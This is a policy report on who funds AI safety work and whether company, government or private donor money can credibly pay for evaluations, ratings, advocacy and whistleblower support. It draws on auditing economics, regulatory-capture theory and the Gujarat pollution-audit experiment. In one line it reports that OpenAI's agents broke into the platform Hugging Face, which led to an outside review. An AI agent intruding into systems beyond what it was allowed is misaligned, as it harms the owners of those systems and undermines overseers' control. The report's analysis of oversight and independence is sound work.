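# Which AI safety work only funders outside government and AI companies can credibly support

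## Who funds AI safety work and what a conflict of interest is

AI safety work aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways nobody intended. It includes laboratory research, tests of new models, and political work on rules for AI companies. The AI companies discussed here are the developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which people in the field often call labs. Money for safety work comes from those companies, governments, foundations, pooled donor funds and individuals. Part of the work involves evaluating AI companies or the governments that regulate them, so the funder is sometimes also the one being evaluated.

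### Where the money comes from

Company spending is the hardest to estimate because the cost of in-house safety teams is part of much larger research budgets. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that partly covers how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers only eight days at one company, relies on the company's own classification of safety work, and excludes salaries.

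Company funding for outsiders is easier to count, and the cash grants are mostly small. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the fund. The fund now appears to be winding down, with no new grantees in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who gives what. In November OpenAI promised $2 million to a research network on AI and children, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

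Companies give more readily in kind than in cash. The chip maker Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports a far bigger pledge, but it consists of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services rather than research on whether OpenAI's own models are safe.

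Governments fund AI safety work mainly through state AI institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an extra £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute (about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same package includes a new state laboratory for AI and biosecurity that will run partly on company resources, with OpenAI and Anthropic contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models.

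The American counterpart of the UK institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny centre that has no permanent leader, no longer publishes its research and has staff who report to the White House. A House committee voted in June to advance a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). US agencies also fund university research. One joint programme, AI Forge, offers awards of about $1.5 million over a year for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

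The figures for foundations and pooled funds are better, though still rough. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest giver. It mostly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a new funder with a programme called AI resilience. The sums below come from Manifund.

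| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Major donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
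| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
| Three smaller grantmakers | $7m | $23m | Various, including Coefficient Giving |

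Many of these entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks generally, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the upper limit for all its causes combined. With these caveats, the rows total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

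Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over 70% of the 2025 sum and just over half of the 2026 one. The concentration by donor is greater still, because Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Todd, an adviser to that fund, had already written in an earlier post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than half of all philanthropic money in the field, and that the groups it supported often got 80% of their funding from it. Coefficient Giving itself calls this a weakness. Many of its leading grantees want no single source to supply most of their income. It also argues that a policy group's donors affect how much influence the group has, and that a group working on European policy, for example, gains from recognisably European backers.

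Strictly defined, an independent private funder is a foundation or donor that is neither a government nor an AI company and has no material stake in one. The OpenAI Foundation, second in the table for 2026, does not meet this definition. Other cases are less clear. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

Individual donors fund most of the foundations, and their number is about to grow. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the listing, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy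 if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even a small part would far exceed the present totals, and it would come from fortunes made in the companies that safety work examines.

Individuals also matter in elections because American foundations may not give to campaigns. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that more than $100 million of the money behind one campaign group hostile to AI regulation came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026, pro-safety groups had also become a major source of campaign money.

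Few recipients have only one type of funder. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, takes donations from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Georgetown University centre among the main supporters. The Georgetown centre is itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, so funders listed separately may share a source of money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside research, combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several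 philanthropies, with no published breakdown of how much each contributed.

### Conflict of interest, capture and the funding effect

A person has a conflict of interest when a separate interest, such as income, could sway their judgement on a matter, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a defendant company has one even if every ruling is correct, so saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of misconduct.

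Capture, by contrast, means that a regulator or watchdog has actually been steered towards the interests of those it oversees. Money can cause this, but officials may also hope for jobs in the industry, or come to see problems as the industry does because it supplies most of their information. A related weakness is access dependence, which means relying on an AI company for models, data or permission to publish. An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still become unable to do its work if they withdraw access.

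A funding effect is a measured association between who paid for a study and the study's topic or conclusions. Researchers find one by comparing many studies, so it cannot show that any particular study is biased. It can also arise without dishonesty. Suppose a company gives grants only to scientists who already expect its products to be safe. Each scientist may report exactly what the data show, but the body of work will still favor the company because scientists with other expectations didn't get the money to run their experiments.

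Disputes about funding often confuse three questions: whether the funder biased the work, whether it could have, and whether a reasonable outsider would trust the result less. For example, an evaluator might earn most of its income from the company whose model it tests, and report that the model is safe. To find out whether the money biased the report, someone has to repeat the tests or compare the report with others by evaluators funded on different terms. Whether the money could have biased it depends on who can cancel the contract, who sees drafts, and how much the evaluator would lose by reporting that the model is unsafe. The outsider's trust depends on how much of this they can see.

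An honest evaluator working under bad funding terms may write an accurate report that readers sensibly discount, and a biased report may pass for a sound one if nobody knows who paid for it. Most people who rely on safety findings, including legislators, journalists and customers, cannot rerun the tests, so they have to judge the findings by how the work was funded. Credible funding is therefore a more demanding standard than unbiased funding, because the work has to be right and people who cannot check it need good grounds for believing that it is. The test is whether a reasonable reader would believe the work, since someone who distrusts every possible funder gives no guidance on which one to choose.

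### Where a funder can act

A funder can influence research at four points: which questions researchers ask, how they do the work, what they conclude, and what they publish.

Choosing which questions get studied is the least visible form of influence, because there is no record of a study that nobody funded. Every funder has this influence, including the well-meaning ones. Good Ventures has declined to support some conservative policy groups that its advisers thought might do useful work. Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, and applicants can read them before they write a proposal.

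Funders who provide support in kind often influence how the research is done. Credits for one company's models or training service make those systems cheaper to study than a rival's. A company that grants access can also decide which version of a model the researchers see, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on.

Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published. A funder can give up this control, as OpenAI did with its $2 million for research on children. EconoTimes reports that the participating teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. But OpenAI still chose to pay for research on children rather than on some other effect of its products. Researchers who hope for another grant may also soften their wording without anyone at the company asking them to.

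States and private donors can influence the work they fund in the same ways. If a government institute stops publishing, as the American one has, outsiders learn nothing from its tests, however well its staff carry them out. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "contrary to the values of SFF". A donor is free to do that, but other grantees will have noticed and may be more careful about what they say publicly.

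### The activities and the claim under test

The need for a particular kind of money may vary with the work, and "AI safety" covers at least eight activities:

- Basic alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people give them, and for the reasons they sometimes fail to.
- Testing models means finding out what they can do and how they behave, for instance whether one could help an attacker or evade human control.
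- Checking companies' safety claims means examining the evidence behind a company's assurances or its account of an incident, as Redwood Research did when OpenAI brought it in after OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face.
- Rating and criticising companies means comparing their safety practices in public and naming those that fall short.
- Scrutinising regulators and state AI institutes means asking whether they do their job well and whether industry or politicians have captured them.
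- Scrutinising governments' own use of AI covers systems in such places as policing, welfare and the armed forces, where the state is the user and often also the rule-maker.
- Advocacy and litigation try to change the law, or to enforce it through the courts, against the wishes of companies or governments where necessary.
- Support for whistleblowers gives legal, financial and practical help to people who disclose wrongdoing from inside a company or public body.

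This report tests the claim that some of these activities need outside money, meaning money from independent private funders. In its strong form, the claim is that no contract, disclosure rule or pooled fund can make company or state money good enough for a given activity. A single arrangement that used such money and still produced accurate work that reasonable outsiders trusted would refute the strong form for that activity. In its weak form, the claim is that outside money lowers the risk of bias or raises trust, though other funders may be acceptable under the right safeguards. The weak form would fail if the source of the money made no difference once those safeguards were in place, or if private donors brought conflicts as serious as the ones they were supposed to avoid.

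## Theory: why some work cannot be paid for by those it judges

An evaluator that hopes to work for the same company next year has a financial reason to write a favourable report this year, even if nobody at the company mentions it. Financial auditors have long faced this problem because the organisations they audit hire, pay and sometimes fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that third-party evaluators who need steady demand from AI companies may produce favourable assessments to stay on good terms with them.

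### What an adverse report costs

Suppose that a company hires an evaluator for one year at a time. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *m* is the evaluator's yearly margin on the contract, meaning what it earns beyond its costs and beyond what its staff could earn on other work.
- *d* is the discount factor, or what a dollar due in a year's time is worth to the evaluator today.
- *f* is the probability that the company rehires the evaluator after a favourable report.
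- *a* is the probability that the company rehires it after an adverse report.

An evaluator that always reports favourably earns m this year and has a probability f of being in the same position next year. If V is the value of holding the contract, then V = m + dfV, which gives V = m/(1 − df). By the time the evaluator hands in its report it has already earned this year's margin, so only later years are at stake. Those years are worth dfV after a favourable report and daV after an adverse one. The difference is the cost of the adverse report:

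C = d(f − a)m / (1 − df)

The formula assumes that if a company rehires the evaluator after bad news, the chance of rehiring returns to f, because the company holds no further grudge and the evaluator gives it no new cause for one. It also assumes that a dropped evaluator is never rehired. A lasting grudge would make C larger, and a chance of winning the client back would make it smaller.

As an invented example, suppose the margin is $0.4 million a year, the discount factor is 0.9, and the probability of being rehired is 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.5 after an adverse one. C is then about $0.76 million, or nearly two years' margin. Now suppose the model is unsafe and the evaluator is considering a false report. If outsiders catch one false report in five, the penalty must exceed five times C to deter it. That is about $3.8 million, or more than nine years' margin. A small organisation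 may not be able to pay such a fine, which limits how much fines can achieve.

The rehiring rule matters as much as the fee. If the company rehired the evaluator just as readily after bad news, C would be zero at any fee. If it never did so after bad news, C would rise to about $1.7 million.

The reasoning goes back to Linda DeAngelo's 1981 work on auditing, which *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises. DeAngelo assumed that auditors' costs fall as they learn a client's business. Competing auditors therefore bid below cost for the first year and recover the loss later, which gives the client leverage because it can take those later profits away. But an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose all the others, so its other clients act as a "collateral bond". In the invented example, each other client of the same size is worth about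 $1.7 million in future margin. Three of them would deter a false report, if all three left when it came to light.

Whether they would leave depends on who relies on the evaluation. An auditor's clients want it to have a reputation for strictness because investors and lenders rely on the audit. An AI company without that pressure might prefer a lenient evaluator. There are also few companies at the frontier, so an evaluator with four of them as clients would depend on most of the industry. Simunic and Stein add that nobody had shown that the learning curve exists, but the formula above requires only a margin worth keeping, not a learning curve.

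Evidence from auditing suggests that dependence on fees does not always bias judgment. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) compared how auditors treated larger and smaller clients that might be in financial distress. The larger clients received more warnings that they might not survive, although they should have received fewer if auditors were simply protecting their fees. One plausible reason is that auditors have more to lose, in court and in reputation, when a large client collapses after a clean report. Few AI evaluators face comparable legal or reputational risks yet.

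There is very little direct evidence from AI at this level of theory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator starts to depend on revenue from the companies it evaluates. A simpler version of the simulation suggested that market share would shift towards companies that invest in safety. Two runs that used language models did not match this result, but two runs are too few to support a conclusion either way.

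### Access and donations create the same cost

An evaluator that refuses company money can still face the same calculation. Let m be the yearly value of access to a company's models, in research the evaluator couldn't otherwise do or in donations that this research attracts. Let f and a be the chances that the company renews access after welcome and unwelcome findings, respectively. The loss from an adverse report is again C. METR, for instance, avoids the fee but still depends on access.

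Across the field, external evaluations typically happen because a company has invited or paid for them, and in both cases the company controls the terms, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Companies have reportedly limited what evaluators can see and demanded results on very short deadlines. Independent researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to earlier work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

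Donors can create the same pressure. If a foundation renews grants nine times in ten after findings it likes, and five times in ten after findings it dislikes, its grantees stand to lose exactly as much from an unwelcome finding as in the example. Donors may favor different findings, however. A donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may be least pleased by a report that a model is safe, so grantees would have a reason to exaggerate risks. Longer grants postpone the potential loss but don't remove it.

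### When an industry wins over its regulator

A public body can pay an evaluator without caring whether one company's product sells, but industry may still influence that body. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) gives the classic reason for this doubt, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but it became the standard source for the idea.

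The argument depends on voters having less at stake than industry. A rule that benefits an industry may cost each voter too little to be worth learning about, while the industry gains enough to provide political parties with votes, campaign money and staff in return. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, by Stigler's account, and would have lost a direct and informed vote. They survived because nobody holds such votes, and because a politician can't win office with the support of only the scattered people who object to each favour.

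Stigler's best-known test concerns the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Limits were looser in states with more trucks on farms, better roads and longer average rail journeys, where trucks threatened railways less. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler's results on occupational licensing were much weaker, with over half the coefficients statistically insignificant. But veterinarians, who had an organised group of customers in livestock farmers, won licensing later in states with a lot of livestock.

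If organised opposition slows an industry down, outside donors can fund such opposition. AI companies and their investors are few and rich, while the people AI might harm are numerous and mostly unorganised. Technology investors have put campaign money behind opponents of AI regulation, which is the sort of payment Stigler described. But pro-safety donors now fund campaigns too, so the contest is less lopsided than in the theory.

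Stigler's remedy also resembles the rehiring formula. He thought it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated railways. Reformers had to change the commission's political support and reward its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the railways. In the terms used above, that means setting a equal to f.

Later scholars think that Stigler claimed too much, and a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists this first among the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits, because almost any rule benefits someone. They would require anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that move. Evidence that officials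 later took jobs in the industry makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new regulator, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that weak capture affects most regulatory systems and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, some industry influence over a state AI institute is a reason to have someone outside government watch it, but not to dismiss everything it produces.

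A regulator can also come to favour an industry through private dealings with the people it supervises. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor who observes what the principal can't, and an agent who does the work. In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports the number to the firm. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and the firm can see every payment between the two, the engineer has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both can gain by hiding faults and sharing the proceeds. The firm would then do better not to hire an engineer.

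The secret rewards need not be money. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. For AI, the public is the principal, a state institute or outside evaluator is the supervisor, and the company is the agent. The company might reward the supervisor with early access to models or a later job.

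Tirole's result is less bleak when the principal can observe something else that reveals the true quality, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on it. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler 2000) shows in a similar model that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, roughly evidence that others can verify. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier, which may explain why organisations bring in consultants and rotate civil servants. This counts against embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its models, data and staff. But they also see far more than a visitor would, and an evaluator too distant to see anything would not be useful.

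### Funders who pick people who already agree

In the cases so far, the funder has changed what somebody reports. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a bias that can arise even when every researcher is honest and nobody changes their mind.

Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. A cautious group at Harvard under Bernard Lown counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others needed only days or weeks, because they measured whether the irregular heartbeats stopped. Drug companies funded the people who used the quick measure. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies funded him, but the funded researchers could publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and advise the American drug regulator. When the researcher R. A. Winkle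 found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled their contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more, according to one estimate.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that selection alone could do this. Twenty researchers choose between withholding treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher has a slightly different method, which may make either option look better than it is, and rationally updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of an existing one. The most productive researchers are the most likely to teach newcomers. A company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes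 the drug look better than it is by more than a set amount.

Even modest company funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The effect occurred only when researchers used different methods, since otherwise the company had no basis for selecting among them.

Holman and Bruner also tried adding an independent funder. When it funded everyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, the bias got worse, because a researcher who could run only 60 alone would qualify if the company paid for 20 more, and would then receive money from both. The independent funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging who was productive.

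Foundation money alone may not free safety research from AI companies' influence. The companies give some safety researchers free credits and computing power, which makes those researchers more productive. A foundation that then funds the researchers with the most results may reinforce the companies' choices of whom to support.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that real companies don't know beforehand which researchers' methods will suit them. They built a version of the simulation in which the company learns this from results, and the bias still appeared. Giving out some of the money at random counteracted the bias. They also doubt that an independent funder could reliably tell which work had company backing, because disclosure is poor. Simulations like these show that selection can bias a field, but not by how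 much.

### A test for each kind of work

These arguments lead to three questions about any funder and any piece of work:

- Does the funder gain or lose by the answer? A funder with nothing at stake has no reason to prefer one finding, or to pick people who lean towards it.
- Can the funder end the money or the access once it knows the result? If it can't, an adverse report costs the evaluator nothing.
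- Can outsiders check the result? If they can, false reports are likely to come to light, and a smaller penalty will deter them.

Thurnherr and colleagues likewise say the danger of a conflict of interest depends partly on whether outsiders can verify an evaluation. They suggest giving publicly accountable government bodies a larger role where both companies and third-party evaluators have poor incentives. That is sensible for testing dangerous models, which sometimes requires classified information, but it doesn't help when the government body is the one under scrutiny.

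Companies can most credibly fund basic alignment research, because they generally want their models to do what they intend, and other researchers can repeat published experiments. The main risk is that companies will choose topics selectively, since they have less reason to pay for work that might show their whole approach to be unsafe. Testing models is harder to fund credibly, because a finding of danger can delay a product, and outsiders can repeat the tests only with similar access. Checking a company's safety claims is harder still when the evidence is internal. Ratings, criticism, lawsuits and help for whistleblowers can hurt a company directly, and a company that funds them can stop paying at any time. Companies also have an interest in who scrutinises their regulators, and in whether anyone finds fault with the systems they sell to governments.

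A government usually has less at stake than a company in whether a particular model is safe. But it may have promoted the company as a national success, bought its products or accepted its help, as Britain is doing for its new biosecurity laboratory. It also has a direct interest in what people find out about its own regulators, police and armed forces. Even so, one part of a state can pay for scrutiny of another, as when a legislature funds an auditor to examine a ministry that has no power over the auditor's budget.

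Private donors can almost always withdraw their funding, so their only advantage is that they have no stake in the findings. A donor with a large holding in an AI company loses that advantage and belongs in the company column below for any work that might affect the share price. A donor with strong opinions about AI has no financial stake but can still reward the findings it likes. Disclosure helps most where outsiders can check the work.

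In the table, "with safeguards" means someone other than the body being examined chooses who does the work and decides whether to pay them again. The entries are predictions from theory and need to be checked against evidence.

| Activity | Can outsiders check the work? | Company money | Government money | Private donors with no stake in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment research | Mostly, by repeating experiments | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
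| Testing models | Only with similar access | With safeguards | Acceptable if the state isn't backing the company | Acceptable, but access can still be withdrawn |
| Checking companies' safety claims | Rarely, as much evidence is internal | With safeguards | With safeguards | Acceptable, but access can still be withdrawn |
| Rating and criticising companies | Mostly, where the evidence is public | Not credible | With safeguards | Needed |
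| Scrutinising regulators and state AI institutes | Partly | Not credible | With safeguards | Needed |
| Scrutinising governments' own use of AI | Partly, and rarely for the armed forces | Not credible if the company sells such systems | With safeguards | Needed |
| Advocacy and litigation | The arguments, but not the choice of causes | Not credible against the company's interests | Not credible against the state | Needed |
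| Support for whistleblowers | Rarely, because cases are confidential | Not credible | With safeguards for company staff, doubtful for officials | Needed |

The claim that outside money is needed is strongest for advocacy and litigation, where the table lists no substitute when the target is the state, or when the target is a company and the state is unwilling to act. The claim is weaker for ratings and scrutiny of government, since a well-protected public body might do that work. Evidence could undermine these predictions, for example by showing that company-funded alignment research is as skewed as company-funded testing, or that donors without shares in AI companies fund work as one-sided as anything a company pays for.

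### Whether structure matters more than source

A serious objection to sorting work by funder is that the formula for C does not include who supplies the money. C comes from the gap between f and a, and a rule can close that gap for any payer. If companies had to pay into a common fund, and somebody else assigned evaluators and renewed them without regard to their findings, company money would create no pressure to report favourably, and companies could not select evaluators who already agreed with them. Researchers have tried something similar with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A foundation that drops grantees after disappointing findings, on the other hand, would have a conflict of interest, however independent its wealth.

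*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies this approach to auditing AI companies. It would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require others involved to disclose theirs. It also borrows rules from established auditing, including public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to the same client, and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and company. These rules address several of the problems above, including Tirole's hidden rewards. They do less about dismissal, because a company can still drop an auditor who owns no shares and has made full disclosures.

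The objection seems right for testing and safety claims. Companies have reasons to pay for such work, and a law could require them to, so a funding structure could be built around those payments. The objection also seriously weakens the strong form of the claim.

Other work has no paying customer and no legal mandate. Financial audits exist because investors want them and the law requires them. No AI company needs a lawsuit against itself, and it is hard to imagine companies volunteering to finance a fund that would bring one. A legislature could force them to pay, or pay from taxes, but then the money would depend on politicians who may be the fund's next target. The people who might benefit are scattered, as in Stigler's account, and each has too little at stake to organise payment.

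The lack of a structure results from present law and politics, so it could change. For example, courts could award costs to successful claimants, which would fund some litigation without a donor, though somebody would first have to pay to bring the case. Ratings are the most likely exception, because insurers and investors, who are neither AI companies nor governments, might come to want independent judgements of AI companies' safety, as lenders want credit ratings, and could pay for them. However, many investors would hold shares in the companies being rated.

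## Experiments on paid auditors, disclosure and trust

The rehiring formula predicts that auditors will report more honestly if the organisations they audit can neither choose nor drop them. A large field experiment with pollution auditors in India tested something close to this. Laboratory experiments have examined whether people who work for one side can still judge fairly, and what happens when they disclose whom they work for.

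### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had some of the protections that people now propose for AI auditing. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

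These rules did little good. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

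- The researchers assigned each treated plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

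Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the control plants, which still hired their own auditors. The discrepancy was especially large for fine particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the rechecks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

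Auditors at treated plants were about 80% less likely to report a false reading, which means about one reading in twenty was still false. They also still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit (39%, compared with 14% in the rechecks).

About six months after the last audits, the treated plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the control plants. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

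The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% over the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour at the plants that had reason to fear punishment. Similarly, an accurate report on an AI model may change little unless a regulator, customer or insurer is prepared to act on it.

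### How much the payment mattered

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show what central payment alone would have achieved. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones, even if the fee came from a pool. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

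The results give some clues about the effects of the treatment's separate parts. Treated auditors reported higher pollution from the start, a year before the accuracy bonus began. Their readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it did, but its timing was not randomised, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent recheck.

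In the experiment, the same audit firms reported differently under different terms, so the results cannot be explained only by the new terms attracting more honest firms. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for treated and control plants at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at control plants. An AI evaluator's past integrity may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave under a worse contract.

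The pool held money raised for the study rather than payments from the plants. The experiment therefore removed both company money and the company's choice of auditor, and it did not test a pool that companies pay into. In theory, the source of the money should make no difference to the auditors, but plants that paid into the pool might have lobbied over the size of the fee or the rules for choosing auditors, and a two-year study with outside money would not reveal that.

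Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays a rating agency can affect its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This comparison was not an experiment, and it also doesn't separate the effect of who pays from the effect of the payer's power to withdraw the money.

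Gujarat's regulator adopted a version of the scheme on January 23, 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Under the new guidelines, auditors are randomly assigned and someone double-checks their work. 3ie's summary does not mention a central pool or a bonus for accuracy. If the regulator left those out, the permanent scheme lacks the parts of the experiment that dealt with payment, so the experiment's results may not apply to it. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the benefits could fade if auditors and recheckers began to collude, and two years may be too short to show whether that happens.

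### Working for one side

Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have deliberately made up numbers. But an evaluator who is trying to be fair may still see the evidence from the client's point of view, and changing the fee may not prevent this.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five problems for which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

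This difference is modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, did not differ significantly. But the auditors had no money at stake and no real client to please. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The title may have made them stricter with everyone, or some may have guessed from it what the researchers were looking for.

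A second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent advising each of them. After giving their advice, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

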